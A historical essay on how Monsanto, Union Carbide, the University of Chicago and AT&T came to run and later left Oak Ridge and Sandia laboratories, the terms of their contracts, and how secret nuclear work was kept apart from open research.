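Monsanto's vice-president, Charles Thomas, expected Clinton Laboratories to build the country's first peacetime research reactor and its first reactor for generating electricity. In early 1946 he persuaded Eugene Wigner, who had clashed with DuPont over Hanford, to come from Princeton as research director. Thomas put a Monsanto manager in charge of administration.

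The laboratory had two main reactor projects. Wigner cared most about the high-flux reactor, which would produce an unusually dense stream of neutrons for testing the materials of later reactors. Monsanto cared more about the Daniels Pile, a gas-cooled reactor intended to show American industry that nuclear electricity was possible. Its designer, Farrington Daniels, would have accepted an inferior reactor to have it a year earlier. Wigner would not approve the design until physicists had checked basics such as the reactor's critical size.

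Monsanto's reasons for being at Oak Ridge resembled General Electric's at Knolls. According to the ORNL Review's *High-Flux Years*, part of the laboratory's own fiftieth-anniversary history, Monsanto worked on a "no-profit, no-loss" basis and was attracted mainly by the prospect of inside knowledge of reactors and good publicity. The contract did carry a fee of up to $65,000 a month, presumably to cover the company's overheads. In 1947 Thomas asked to raise the limit to $100,000.

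Wigner left for Princeton that summer. He blamed the bureaucracy and complained mostly about the government. The Army's representative at Clinton had employed 54 people to oversee the laboratory, 29 of whom examined research and development. They even checked the titles of books the library ordered. Monsanto's managers protested that the Army was taking over their job.

The laboratory also had critics in the AEC's General Advisory Committee, a panel of leading scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer. They wanted one central laboratory for reactor work, preferably near Chicago, and doubted that good scientists would stay in rural Tennessee. "Clinton will not live even if it is built up," Oppenheimer said. The AEC's general manager, Carroll Wilson, and its research director, James Fisk, thought the real problem was poor management. They hoped to keep Monsanto and improve its management.

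In April 1947 the AEC sided with Oppenheimer's panel on the high-flux reactor but offered Monsanto three more years at Clinton. According to Hewlett and Duncan, the AEC's official historians, Wilson told Thomas on 2 May that a private company should not control a reactor that other AEC projects would need for research. Thomas replied that General Electric was building a reactor at Schenectady. Four days later he telegraphed that Monsanto did not want the laboratory without the high-flux reactor. The AEC gave in the same day, but Monsanto then insisted on building the reactor at Dayton, where it had its own research laboratory, or at St. Louis, where it had its headquarters. David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, suspected that General Electric's success in getting Knolls had encouraged Thomas to hold out for a similar deal, and he did not want to make another. Monsanto withdrew on 22 May but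 agreed to stay until the AEC found a successor.

Someone suggested bringing back DuPont. Lilienthal thought that a contract the AEC had to beg for would make the AEC part of DuPont.

### Chicago wins the contract and loses it

Fisk considered two industrial firms, the Standard Oil Development Company and Kellex, but decided that Clinton's scientists would be happier working under a university. A new association of fourteen Southern universities was interested but admitted that it was not ready. That left the University of Chicago, which already ran the AEC's Argonne laboratory and had run Clinton during the war. On 25 September 1947 the AEC and the university announced that Chicago would run Clinton again.

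The two sides still had to agree on who would set salaries, decide hiring standards and audit purchases. Chicago also needed a director, and six candidates either refused the post or failed to satisfy everyone. In early December, a month after the university was supposed to take over, the AEC's manager at Oak Ridge complained that the university had not requested any security clearances or sent any permanent administrators. A chemist from Chicago agreed to serve as temporary director, but the university still had no plan for the laboratory.

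Lilienthal had begun to think that the AEC's research leaned too heavily on universities. On a visit to Tennessee in early November, he informally asked Carbide's managers whether they might take over Clinton and make it a strong industrial laboratory. They were not enthusiastic, and their main concern was a labour dispute.

Workers at K-25 belonged to unions in the Congress of Industrial Organizations, while those at Clinton had joined a union in the rival American Federation of Labor. In December 1946 Monsanto signed a contract with better benefits than the one Carbide had just signed, and Carbide's unions spent the next year trying to match it. More than thirty negotiating sessions failed. On 4 December 1947 the members authorised a strike, and the government prepared to use its emergency powers. The ORNL Review refers to a strike that month, but according to Hewlett and Duncan's more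 detailed account, the two sides broke the deadlock on 8 December and signed a contract three days later without a stoppage.

The threat caused widespread alarm, because an AEC official told Congress that a sudden shutdown might permanently damage the plant. Carbide concluded that a single employer at Oak Ridge would make labour peace easier, and told the AEC it would take the laboratory after all.

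This weakened Wilson's position, because he thought Carbide might leave Oak Ridge altogether if he insisted on Chicago. The AEC could manage for some time with a demoralised laboratory, but it could not risk losing the operator of K-25. Because it ran the factory, Carbide had an advantage over any university in the contest for the laboratory.

### Black Christmas

Wilson chose Carbide on Christmas Eve. Two days later he put the case to the commissioners at the Maryland house where Lilienthal was recovering from influenza. Two of the five commissioners were away. The Oak Ridge manager, reflecting Carbide's views, argued that an industrial firm and a university had such different personnel policies that running the two side by side would cause endless trouble. The commissioners agreed to ask the University of Chicago to withdraw. The university's representatives, who had come to Washington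 on 27 December to arrange the transfer, were dumbfounded.

The AEC also decided to move all reactor development, including the high-flux reactor, to Argonne. Clinton's scientists learned in the same week that they would work for a chemical company and lose their most important project. Fisk brought the news and was unwelcome at the Christmas parties. At a New Year's Eve party, the guests sang new words to "Deck the Halls" that accused him of stealing their reactors.

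The staff complained that the AEC was demoting a national laboratory to a factory for radioisotopes (radioactive materials for medicine and research) and chemical processing. The Southern universities protested to President Truman. Oppenheimer telephoned Wigner and the physicist Isidor Rabi to ask whether Carbide could manage academic research, and neither could assure him that it could. These complaints reflected a common belief that only universities and private research institutions offered the right conditions for basic science. Carbide promised to emphasise basic research, but few at Oak Ridge believed it and some talked of resigning, according to *Research*, a chapter of the Department of Energy's official history.

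The scientists had good reason to doubt that Carbide could manage physicists and biologists. The company had got the job largely because it was already at Oak Ridge. It had staff and offices there, knew chemical engineering, and could take over within weeks.

### Did Carbide damage the research?

The scientists feared both Carbide becoming the operator and reactor work moving to Argonne. The move could have crippled the laboratory under any operator. Oak Ridge might have lost the high-flux reactor even under Chicago, because Oppenheimer's panel had wanted to move it long before anyone considered Carbide.

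The move failed within months. Argonne's director, Walter Zinn, did not want to decide what other laboratories could build. He also thought the high-flux reactor was too dangerous to build near Chicago, a city of about four million people. Its fuel would keep producing heat after a shutdown, so if the cooling water stopped, the metal around the fuel might melt and release radioactive material. The AEC's safety committee, led by the physicist Edward Teller, shared his concern. The AEC eventually built the 30,000-kilowatt reactor in Idaho to Oak Ridge's design, and it started up in 1952.

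Oak Ridge got its own reactors less directly. Its engineers had built a model of the high-flux reactor to test the controls and water flow. In 1949 Alvin Weinberg, the physicist who led the laboratory's research, proposed putting uranium in it and assured the AEC's staff that he did not plan to turn it into a reactor. The model sustained a chain reaction in February 1950, and the AEC then let the laboratory improve the model's cooling and shielding until it could run at 3,000 kilowatts. It operated until 1968, and experiments in it helped show that a boiling-water reactor, later a standard commercial type, would work.

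The Air Force wanted a nuclear-powered bomber, which brought Oak Ridge more reactor work. The aircraft never flew, but the project paid for research on shielding, materials and computing. In December 1950 the laboratory finished a reactor for shielding tests, with its core at the bottom of a pool of water, for only $250,000. Universities later copied the design. Oak Ridge was therefore building reactors again less than three years after Carbide arrived, though this probably owed more to Weinberg's persistence, Argonne's workload and military money than to anything Carbide did.

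Basic science also continued. In the 1950s the biologists Elliot Volkin and Lazarus Astrachan found the first evidence of messenger RNA, the molecule that carries genetic instructions from DNA to the parts of the cell that make proteins. William and Liane Russell used large colonies of mice to study how radiation causes inherited mutations. The physicists Ernest Wollan and Clifford Shull worked out how to use scattered neutrons to study the structure of crystals and magnetic materials, and researchers around the world adopted the method. Wollan and Shull had begun under Monsanto, as had the biology division. Monsanto and Union Carbide thus both accommodated research that had no obvious commercial use to them.

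These results reached other scientists, although secrecy still restricted much of the reactor and weapons work. The laboratory was also open to visiting researchers. Southern universities sent two faculty members to work there in the summer of 1947, and by 1950 the number had risen to 70, where it stayed for many years. Union Carbide's willingness to continue this arrangement suggests that it wanted more than an isotope factory.

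The laboratory also grew despite fears of an exodus, from 2,141 employees in 1947 to more than 3,600 by 1953. Most of the increase came from a merger in February 1950 with the research divisions at Y-12, which enlarged the staff by half. The merger was presumably easier to arrange because Carbide already employed the people on both sides. The AEC had put off new building while it argued over the laboratory's future, but in 1949 it budgeted $20 million to replace the wartime wooden huts. Head counts and construction budgets are poor measures of scientific quality. Honors are a better one, and a 1976 issue of the ORNL Review counted seven living members of the national academies of science and engineering and one Nobel laureate among the laboratory's people. The laureate was presumably Wigner, who had left before Carbide came.

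Carbide's style of management helps explain why it did so little harm. It set work rules and pay, and put Nelson Rucker, a former manager of Y-12, in charge of daily operations. Johnson and Schaffer, who wrote the laboratory's anniversary history, compare him to a city manager because he kept the place running without setting its scientific programme. Carbide had as much trouble as Chicago in finding a scientist to be director. Weinberg, a physicist who had learned reactor design under Wigner, declined in December 1948, saying he was too young and inexperienced, but agreed to direct research. He became director in 1955 and stayed until 1973, so for most of Carbide's time he, rather than the company, decided what the laboratory would study.

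Johnson and Schaffer were writing for an institution that was celebrating itself, and Weinberg contributed the foreword, so their praise for Carbide should be discounted somewhat. In early 1948 Argonne, under Chicago, and Brookhaven, under nine Northeastern universities, both looked much healthier than Oak Ridge, but they also had established leaders, new sites and better locations for recruiting. The broad claim that a company could not run a good research laboratory was wrong, but nobody can know whether Chicago or another university would have run Oak Ridge better.

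### What Carbide earned

Carbide received a fixed fee that came to less than 2 percent of the laboratory's annual budget, according to Johnson and Schaffer. In its negotiations with Chicago, the AEC had been prepared to pay up to 6 percent of estimated operating costs. That was a ceiling, not an agreed fee, but it shows that a university was not necessarily cheaper than a company.

Carbide's terms were more commercial than the other companies'. DuPont and General Electric had each accepted a fee of one dollar at Hanford, though General Electric also got Knolls, and AT&T would take no fee at Sandia. Carbide accepted an ordinary, fairly modest management fee, and the government reimbursed its costs. Unlike Monsanto, it did not demand a reactor of its own as a condition, and it took over the laboratory just when the AEC meant to end reactor work there.

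The company also gained control over labour relations across Oak Ridge, which it had wanted in 1947. This helped for a long time but did not end the disputes. In 1975 the union at K-25 rejected a proposed three-year contract for 4,000 hourly workers and went on strike for a month, the longest stoppage in Oak Ridge's history, according to Y-12 (2013).

### Why Carbide left

In the autumn of 1982, a Carbide executive announced at a dinner for the company's Oak Ridge managers that Carbide would give up its contracts for the three Oak Ridge sites and a uranium enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky. Wilcox (2013), who had worked for the company at Oak Ridge since the war, recalled in *Union Carbide's Last 20 Years in Oak Ridge* that the news stunned the staff. The executive explained that, after careful study, Carbide had decided that the nuclear work did not fit well with its main businesses.

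Companies often give that sort of reason when they would rather not discuss others, but it is plausible. Carbide was a chemical company, and after forty years its contract to manage a government programme had still not become part of its commercial business. Demand for its original service at Oak Ridge was also about to disappear, and in 1985 the government announced that it would close K-25. The public scandal over mercury pollution at Y-12 cannot have prompted the decision, because it broke in 1983, after Carbide had announced its departure. Managers may have known that trouble was coming, however. The disaster at Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, came later still, in December 1984.

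Replacing Carbide was far easier than replacing Monsanto had been. Westinghouse and several other companies competed for the work, and the Department of Energy chose Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, which took over on 1 April 1984. Most of the workforce stayed on under the new employer. Martin Marietta merged with Lockheed in 1995 to form Lockheed Martin, which ran the laboratory until 2000.

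The government then separated the research laboratory from the Y-12 weapons plant. UT-Battelle, a partnership between the University of Tennessee and the non-profit research organisation Battelle, has run Oak Ridge National Laboratory since April 2000, while other contractors have run Y-12.

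## What did AT&T agree to at Sandia?

AT&T took no fee for running Sandia, not even the one-dollar fee that DuPont had taken. It wanted to manage the laboratory by its own methods, with few detailed rules about spending, and the AEC mostly agreed. The two sides signed in October 1949, while the Justice Department was suing to split AT&T up. Some people have suspected that the company took the job to get easier treatment in court.

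The fullest account of the negotiations is Furman's *Contracting in the National Interest* (1988), which Sandia published while AT&T still ran the laboratory. Furman worked largely from Sandia's archives. She quotes several documents that are awkward for AT&T, but she usually gives the company the benefit of the doubt when judging its motives.

### Why the University of California wanted to leave

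Sandia began in 1945 as Z Division, the part of Los Alamos that engineered and assembled everything in a bomb except its nuclear core. Los Alamos was hard to reach and had run out of room, so the division moved to a base near Albuquerque with an airfield. The University of California, which ran Los Alamos, ended up running the second site too, without having formally agreed to. Its president, Robert Sproul, had intended the university's weapons work to end with the war. *History's Coils* (Pelfrey, 2018) records that he said in 1946 he would be very happy to get rid of "bomb making, plutonium, and New Mexico".

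The AEC had its own reasons for wanting a change. When its commissioners inspected the weapons sites in 1946 and 1947, they did not find the large stock of ready bombs they had expected. At Sandia, technicians were sorting parts left over from the war and assembling weapons in a prefabricated hut brought from Utah. In June 1947 the country was making fewer than one bomb every two months, according to the companion history *Sandia National Laboratories* (Furman 1988). Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, wanted the bomb redesigned as a weapon that soldiers could use in the field. He thought this required a production centre with factory managers as well as a laboratory.

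The university had no such managers. Robert Underhill, a university regent, complained in June 1947 that "this whole Sandia matter" had got out of hand, and that the university could not protect its own interests or the government's at a branch site. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, admitted that he contributed very little to Sandia's technical direction. He was busy with Los Alamos, Sandia was far away, and he and his colleagues lacked the engineering background.

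The AEC first asked the Bendix Aviation Corporation to take over only the manufacturing. The regents then asked to give up the rest of Sandia's administration. One suggestion was for the university to keep the research and development, but Paul Larsen, Sandia's director, objected strongly to dividing the work. He thought that whoever designed a weapon should stay responsible for its quality until the finished product passed inspection. At the end of 1948 the university formally asked to leave by 1 July 1949 "or sooner".

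The regents said that a university should not make ordnance in peacetime. They applied this principle narrowly, since the university went on running Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs. Underhill's and Bradbury's practical complaints probably mattered at least as much as this principle.

### Kelly's recommendation and Truman's letter

Larsen proposed that a new non-profit corporation in New Mexico should run Sandia. The AEC did not take up his plan and instead hired Mervin Kelly, executive vice-president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, to study both Sandia and Los Alamos. Kelly spent much of March and April 1949 on the study. He called Los Alamos the best government laboratory he knew of, but thought Sandia would work better as a production organisation under industrial management.

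The AEC then chose AT&T, Kelly's own employer. AT&T owned Western Electric, which manufactured telephone equipment, and the two companies jointly owned Bell Laboratories, which did their research. Together with the local telephone companies, they made up the Bell System. Oliver Buckley, the president of Bell Laboratories, also sat on the AEC's General Advisory Committee. A modern official would probably call this a conflict of interest. But the Technical Board at Los Alamos had recommended an industrial operator before Kelly did, having concluded that Sandia needed engineering experience and commercial administration that the university could not provide. The AEC also considered other firms, and AT&T suited the job. Sandia had to turn physicists' designs into hardware that factories could make in quantity, and Bell Laboratories and Western Electric did similar work with telephones.

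On 10 May 1949 Lilienthal and the military's representatives settled on AT&T. Lilienthal then wrote to President Truman that a sign of his personal interest would be most valuable, and enclosed several draft letters. On 13 May Truman sent one of them to Leroy Wilson, AT&T's president, and a similar letter to Buckley. In a few sentences, Truman told Wilson that the AEC intended to ask Bell Laboratories to direct Sandia, and that the work was extremely urgent and deserved the best possible technical direction (The White House, 1949). He added that Wilson had an opportunity to render "an exceptional service in the national interest", words that Sandia later took as its motto. He did not mention money, liability or the antitrust suit.

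The AEC arranged for Truman to write to Wilson at AT&T about Sandia before the company had heard any details. Wilson replied within four days that he would give the matter "prompt and sympathetic consideration", and pointed out that the AEC had not yet contacted him. A year later, DuPont itself asked Truman for a personal request before taking on Savannah River.

Lilienthal and two colleagues visited Wilson at home on 30 May. Wilson said AT&T already had a heavy load of defence work and did not want more, but would accept in the national interest if it took no fee and the AEC could settle his worries about the antitrust suit. He formally accepted on 1 July. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August, the day the AEC, the university and Western Electric signed their handover agreement, according to Sandia Lab News' *Timeline shows key negotiations that launched Sandia Lab*.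 The test made Sandia's work more urgent but did not influence AT&T's decision.

### No fee and few rules about spending

Like DuPont, AT&T refused a fee because it feared the "merchants of death" label. The AEC already had a no-profit contract with the group of universities that ran Brookhaven, and in January 1948 it had proposed using a similar clause in other research contracts.

General James McCormack, who headed the AEC's weapons division, would have preferred AT&T to take a fee. He wanted the AEC to be able to criticise the operation and "make AT&T pay for blunders". Under cost reimbursement, the fee is the only money the government can hold back as a penalty. It is also awkward to complain about a company that takes no fee. McCormack's remark comes from notes that Sandia's lawyer, Kimball Prince, made of a conversation with him in 1959, so hindsight may have affected the wording.

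Fred Lack, the Western Electric vice-president who negotiated for the company, would not accept a fee. In exchange, he argued, AT&T should be free to run Sandia within broad limits. The AEC's first draft, which its lawyer Bennett Boskey brought to a meeting in early August, was long and resembled the Bendix contract, with a detailed clause defining the costs of the work. Lack thought the whole contract might fit on a page, and offered to write it himself once the lawyers had finished arguing.

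Lack wanted the contract to require "good industrial practice" instead of listing allowable costs. If Sandia paid to move an engineer's family from New Jersey to New Mexico, a government auditor working from an itemised contract would reject the bill unless moving expenses were on the list. Under Lack's standard, he would ask whether a well-run manufacturer would have paid it. This mattered more because AT&T took no fee. A contractor can cover a few rejected bills out of its fee, but AT&T would have lost money on every one.

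The AEC accepted Lack's standard, and the parties later replaced it with a reference to Western Electric's own practices. Prince said the broad wording would give Sandia flexibility in a new field while still giving the AEC something to measure it against. It was a rather weak measure, especially after the change, because the AEC was then judging the company's management by the company's own practices.

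McCormack had a good argument, but losing a fee would hardly have hurt AT&T, the largest corporation in the world. Sandia's operating budget for fiscal year 1951 was $62 million. At the rate Union Carbide earned at Oak Ridge, a little under 2 percent, the fee would have been about $1.2 million. The public rebuke might have hurt more. The AEC could still decline to renew the contract, which ran only to the end of 1953. It would then have had to find another operator for a laboratory it considered vital, as it had just had to do at Oak Ridge.

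According to Furman, the government could refuse reimbursement only for costs caused by the "willful misconduct or bad faith" of the corporation's controlling officers. It still had to cover honest mistakes, however expensive, and misconduct by ordinary employees. Other government contractors had a long list of exceptions. Sandia also drew its money from a government bank account, so AT&T did not have to advance funds and wait for repayment.

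In return, AT&T agreed that the AEC would decide who owned inventions made at Sandia, and that the company could not profit from selling Sandia anything except communications equipment.

### Who would pay for a disaster

The parties all recognised that work on atomic weapons carried "unusual, unpredictable and abnormal risks". Western Electric and Bell Laboratories insisted that the government bear all liability for deaths, injuries and damage, as well as the cost of any lawsuits. The AEC agreed, even where the contractor or its employees had been negligent. DuPont had obtained much the same protection in 1942, but that was during the war.

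Phillip Wesson, a lawyer for Western Electric, argued that the indemnity was hardly a separate promise. He reasoned that a contractor reimbursed by the government for everything was in effect an instrument of the government, so the government should naturally bear its risks. But Walter Brown, the company's general counsel, feared that the promise might cover losses only up to the amount Congress had already provided, which "might be wholly inadequate for the sort of disaster that is possible".

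The AEC therefore asked the Comptroller General, Lindsay Warren, for a ruling. It could cite a secret wartime contract with a similar clause, which had passed the same test in 1943. Warren replied on 6 October 1949, the day the companies signed, that his office would not object to the indemnity, because the Atomic Energy Act let the AEC make contracts in the interest of the common defence and security. He also agreed that the contract's $10 million spending limit did not apply to the indemnity. But he recognised that the government might need further appropriations to meet its obligations. After a catastrophe, AT&T might therefore have had to wait for Congress to vote the money, even though the AEC's promise was valid.

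AT&T had far less freedom over secrecy than over management. The AEC kept responsibility for security and wrote the regulations, which Western Electric and Sandia agreed to follow in guarding Restricted Data and preventing espionage, sabotage and theft. Sandia also had to keep its drawings, accounts, letters and other records and hand them over whenever the AEC asked, so the AEC could inspect almost anything despite the loose standard for spending.

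The agreement still had its original number in 1988, and Furman thought its essentials would fit on two or three pages. Its appendices had grown much longer, mainly because the government had added requirements on accounting, small businesses and equal employment.

### A company with $1,000 and no laboratory

Western Electric ran Sandia through a subsidiary it set up, Sandia Corporation, which joined the contract and took on its obligations. A small New Mexico business already had the name "Sandia" and agreed to give it up. Western Electric bought all 100 shares in the corporation for $1,000, the legal minimum, and the corporation put the money into government savings bonds.

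That was all it owned, since even the laboratory's furniture belonged to the government. Furman tells of a United States marshal who came to the laboratory on legal business in 1979. The staff took him to the treasurer's office and showed him a box containing a $1,000 bond, which they said was the corporation's entire assets. He looked round the comfortable office and did not believe them. An accident victim could have collected almost nothing from the corporation, and so depended on the government's indemnity.

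AT&T supplied very few of Sandia's employees. When Sandia Corporation took over on 1 November 1949, the laboratory had 1,742 employees, 14 of whom had come from the Bell System. (Sandia Lab News puts the total at 1,720.) By April 1953 the number from Bell had grown to about 70. In 1987 it was 13 out of 8,200.

But those few held the most important posts. The organisation chart for the first day lists men from Western Electric and Bell Laboratories as president, vice-president, director of development, treasurer, comptroller and purchasing agent. Larsen, the former director, became a consultant to the president. Below these officers, engineers who had been in Z Division since 1945 still ran the engineering and field-test departments. Seven of Sandia's first nine presidents came from Bell Laboratories and the other two from Western Electric.

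The contract also let Sandia borrow specialists from anywhere in the Bell System for as long as it needed them. In March 1950, for example, Western Electric transferred a lawyer, Frank Dewey, to be Sandia's first full-time counsel. The AEC got senior managers and access to expertise through the contract, and kept the workforce it already had. It needed the managers most in the early 1950s, when Sandia spent about equally on producing and developing weapons and was moving more production to other contractors. From the 1957 fiscal year, research, development and testing took a growing share of the budget.

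Furman describes AT&T's attitude to Sandia as traditionally "arms-length". That description fits the 1987 staffing figures but is less accurate for the early years, when the company's own people filled most of the top jobs.

### Did AT&T take Sandia to escape the antitrust suit?

The Justice Department sued AT&T and Western Electric on 14 January 1949, four months before Truman's letter, accusing them of monopolising telephone equipment. According to History of Computer Communications' *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit*, the department asked the court to separate Western Electric from AT&T, split Western Electric into three companies and make it sell its half of Bell Laboratories to AT&T. AT&T would also have had to buy its equipment by competitive bidding.

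At the meeting on 30 May, Wilson pointed out that the AEC wanted AT&T at Sandia because its research and manufacturing companies worked so closely together, while the Justice Department was trying to separate them. The next day McCormack reported that AT&T would take the job "providing the Commission can establish the position relative to pending antitrust action". This condition is good evidence that the antitrust suit affected the negotiations.

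Wilson openly asked for something less than leniency, an assurance that the government would not use the Sandia contract against AT&T in court. On 6 June the AEC's lawyers met two senior Justice Department officials, including the head of the Antitrust Division, who agreed that there was no antitrust reason to keep AT&T out of Sandia. Wilson then asked for a record showing that the government had approached AT&T first. He also wanted a statement for stockholders, and he wanted Truman to know about his concerns in case a reporter asked. He feared being accused of using Sandia as "a wedge" in the case.

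The most suspicious document is a memorandum Wilson wrote for his own files. Lilienthal had told him about conversations with Truman and Tom Clark, the Attorney General. Wilson recorded that Truman thought AT&T had no need to worry. He also recorded a hint from Lilienthal that the Justice Department had "no program" to press the suit, and a feeling that the Bell System could carry on "without further attack". Wilson added that he was inferring this, and nobody seems to have put it in writing to him.

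Furman's endnote dates the memorandum to 15 August, six weeks after Wilson accepted on 1 July, so it is poor evidence of why he accepted. Her account nonetheless presents these assurances first, as if they had led him to accept. The memorandum is better evidence of what he believed in the weeks before the companies signed in October, while AT&T could still withdraw.

If there was a secret bargain, the government did not keep its side very well. AT&T asked to postpone the antitrust case and was refused. Even so, little happened until 1951. This could mean that someone was helping AT&T, but the Justice Department was also short of money and staff and had many other antitrust suits to run. The case stayed open for seven years in all.

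By the time it ended, Dwight Eisenhower was president, and his administration was friendlier to business. Stanley Barnes, his antitrust chief, had inherited 144 active cases and wanted to clear them quickly. In private meetings in 1953, Justice Department officials suggested they might let AT&T keep Western Electric if the company gave them something to show in return. The Defense Department also lobbied Barnes to drop the suit. AT&T had persuaded it that breaking up Western Electric would harm national security, because the company was building missiles, managing Sandia and about to start work on an air-defence system.

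Under the settlement of January 1956, AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license its patents and stay out of almost every business except regulated communications. Western Electric could make equipment only for the Bell System and the government. It also had to sell Westrex, a subsidiary that made film sound equipment and had sales of $16 million in 1955, according to the trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting. Despite these restrictions, AT&T avoided the break-up that the suit was meant to bring about. The House Judiciary Committee's *Consent Decree Program of the Department of Justice* (1958) contains seven days of subcommittee hearings on how the settlement was working.

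Writers outside Sandia are somewhat more sceptical than Furman. John Brooks, whose 1975 history of the telephone company she cites, questioned AT&T's motives and concluded that both the lawsuit and a wish to serve the country had influenced it. *Mother of Invention*, a review essay in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the Cold War as a boon for Bell Laboratories and argues that managing Sandia and working on missile defences let the Bell System claim special legal treatment as a national asset. The newest full history, Olmstead and Johnson's *From Nuclear Weapons to Global Security* (2024), was co-written by a historian at Sandia, so it is not an outside view.

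AT&T and the government probably made no explicit trade. AT&T did not seek the job, the government refused its one clear request for relief, and a different administration settled the case for several reasons of its own. But good will in the AEC and the Defense Department mattered much more than a fee to a company facing a break-up, so Furman goes too far when she writes that AT&T had little to gain except the government's good will. AT&T did not need a promise, because once it was running Sandia, defence officials had their own reason to want the Bell System kept whole, and by the mid-1950s they were saying so to the Justice Department.

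### Why AT&T left

On 5 May 1992, AT&T and the Department of Energy announced that the company would not seek another contract when the current one expired on 30 September 1993. Al Narath, Sandia's president, who had returned from Bell Laboratories in 1989, gave the reasons in *AT&T's Departure* (1992), in the laboratory's newspaper, Sandia Lab News, to employees worried about their jobs and pensions.

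Narath said that AT&T was no longer a monopoly. A later antitrust case had led to the break-up of the Bell System in 1984, and the company now had to compete for customers, who might dislike its connection with nuclear weapons. He also thought that Sandia needed AT&T less than before. After more than forty years, the laboratory could largely supply its own leaders, and other companies could now run it. Finally, the Department of Energy was imposing more requirements and managing its sites more directly, which left the contractor with less influence.

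The Department's growing control undid much of the 1949 bargain. Lack had given up a fee in exchange for the freedom to manage, and by 1992 AT&T had less of that freedom and still no fee. The break-up had also already happened, so running Sandia no longer helped AT&T defend itself against one. That probably made leaving easier, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because AT&T agreed to the break-up in December 1981, signed a new Sandia contract in October 1983 and stayed for another ten years.

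Narath admitted that he had seen as early as 1989 that AT&T might leave, and had tried unsuccessfully to strengthen the relationship. The newspaper told employees that the decision was entirely AT&T's and that the Department had not encouraged it. Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico praised AT&T for a "unique and patriotic management service" and said the company had never made any money from Sandia.

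The Department chose Martin Marietta as the next operator in July 1993, according to Sandia Lab News' *DOE Picks Martin Marietta to Manage Sandia* (1993). The handover was simpler because Sandia's staff already worked for Sandia Corporation, which Western Electric had set up for $1,000. Martin Marietta took ownership of the corporation on 1 October, and the staff kept the same employer.

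## How was classified work kept apart from the companies' open research?

The companies did their secret nuclear work on guarded government sites and in separate organisations. The government set rules on who could see the results and what anyone could publish. These measures controlled documents fairly well, but they had less control over people, who moved between secret and open work and kept the skills they had learned. The companies wanted some of this movement, especially General Electric, which had taken on Hanford partly to get a laboratory where its engineers could learn about reactors.

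### Rules that followed people from job to job

People who knew Restricted Data, the category of nuclear secrets that Congress created in 1946, had to keep it secret even after they changed jobs. An engineer who left Knolls for an ordinary General Electric factory still could not discuss reactor designs with his new colleagues unless they had clearance too.

Some people took the rule to cover almost everything they knew. *Security and the shaping of identity for nuclear specialists* (Johnston, 2011) describes a University of Chicago academic who hesitated to take an engineering post in Canada because a colleague had warned him that teaching students there could get him convicted of revealing atomic secrets. Canadian administrators told him he was safe as long as he did not directly pass on specific technical information from the secret projects.

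That distinction between information and skill was the weak point of the rule. An engineer who had learned at Hanford to seal uranium in aluminium was not allowed to describe the fuel to a new employer, but he could still use his welding skills there. Galison (2004) points out in *Removing Knowledge* that former employees could apply solutions they had learned on classified problems to unclassified ones "outside the fence". Trade secrets raise the same difficulty, because an employee who leaves may use general skills but not the employer's confidential knowledge.

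The main contractors also agreed to limit hiring from one another, because skilled people were scarce. A worker at Hanford could not apply to DuPont for a job at Savannah River without permission from General Electric, his employer. As a side effect, the agreement kept people who knew secrets where they were.

### Fences and separate organisations

Most of the secret sites were remote, and guards controlled who entered. As the first Hanford reactor neared completion in July 1944, the plant set up a department for guards, patrols and investigations. Within eight months, that department had more staff than the one that ran the reactors.

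Some secret work was done outside the main secured sites. By 1947 Knolls had 650 employees, more than it had room for. Wise reports in *Science at General Electric* that they filled the available space in the company's own Research Laboratory in Schenectady, then spread into an abandoned tank factory and a former radar station. At Savannah River, DuPont's subcontractors had to set aside isolated offices and locked storage on their own premises. One architectural firm needed the highest clearance for 175 employees to design the buildings of a heavy-water plant, presumably because the drawings could reveal how the plant worked and how much it could make. The investigations took so long that the AEC at one point gave the draughtsmen emergency clearances.

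The companies also put secret work in separate organisations. AT&T went furthest, running Sandia through a corporation with its own staff. DuPont created a division called TNX within its explosives department, so engineers could move in and out of it without changing employers. The choice between a subsidiary and a division probably mattered more for accounts and liability than for secrecy, since the same security rules applied to both.

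### Compartmentalisation

Compartmentalisation limits each person to the secrets their task requires. According to Quist, civilians introduced it first, although many scientists on the Manhattan Project complained about it and blamed the Army. The National Defense Research Committee, which President Roosevelt set up in June 1940 to apply science to weapons, adopted it to convince the armed services that academics could keep secrets. Frank Jewett, the president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, was one of the committee's eight members. The committee's secretary later thought that such rigid limits had been unnecessary but had probably made the services more willing to share information at the start.

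General Groves then applied the practice throughout the Manhattan Project. DuPont was used to military secrecy but disliked the effect on its engineers. In a company account that Johnston quotes, DuPont complained that it had to tell them "what must be done but not why", which discouraged the independent criticism engineering normally depends on.

Compartmentalisation also conflicted with safety. Operators who did not understand a reactor could not run it properly or recognise a dangerous fault. DuPont therefore had to give a large group of operators fairly complete information, while trying not to frighten them into resigning. Quist reports that compartmentalisation caused at least one significant delay, and mentions an allegation that it nearly led to an accidental chain reaction at Y-12.

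### Review before publication

In November 1945 Groves asked a committee of scientists under Richard Tolman, of the California Institute of Technology, what the government could safely publish. John Manley, a Los Alamos physicist who later helped to run the review system, described the committee's work in Physics Today in 1950. It divided the project's information into three classes:

- The government could release the first class at once. This included medical research, elementary reactor theory, and the chemistry of fluorocarbons, which industry needed.
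- The second class included the nuclear properties of certain isotopes and the operation of production units. Its release would depend on international events.
- The third class included weapon designs, production figures and stocks of material. The committee wanted this kept secret until the threat of atomic war had really diminished.

A chemist at Oak Ridge who wanted to publish a paper needed three approvals. The laboratory's director first had to confirm that the paper complied with a written guide. A reviewer from the staff of one of the major laboratories then checked it in detail and made sure that publishing it would not harm the government's position on patents. Finally, a central office decided whether to release it.

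Scientists therefore made most of the judgements themselves, but officials were slow to exempt harmless work from review. Tolman's committee had recommended in January 1946 that the government release a few whole fields, so that nobody would have to review each paper in them. Officials did not recognise any unclassified areas of research until September 1948. Manley blamed the delay on a postwar panic about anything connected with "the Atom".

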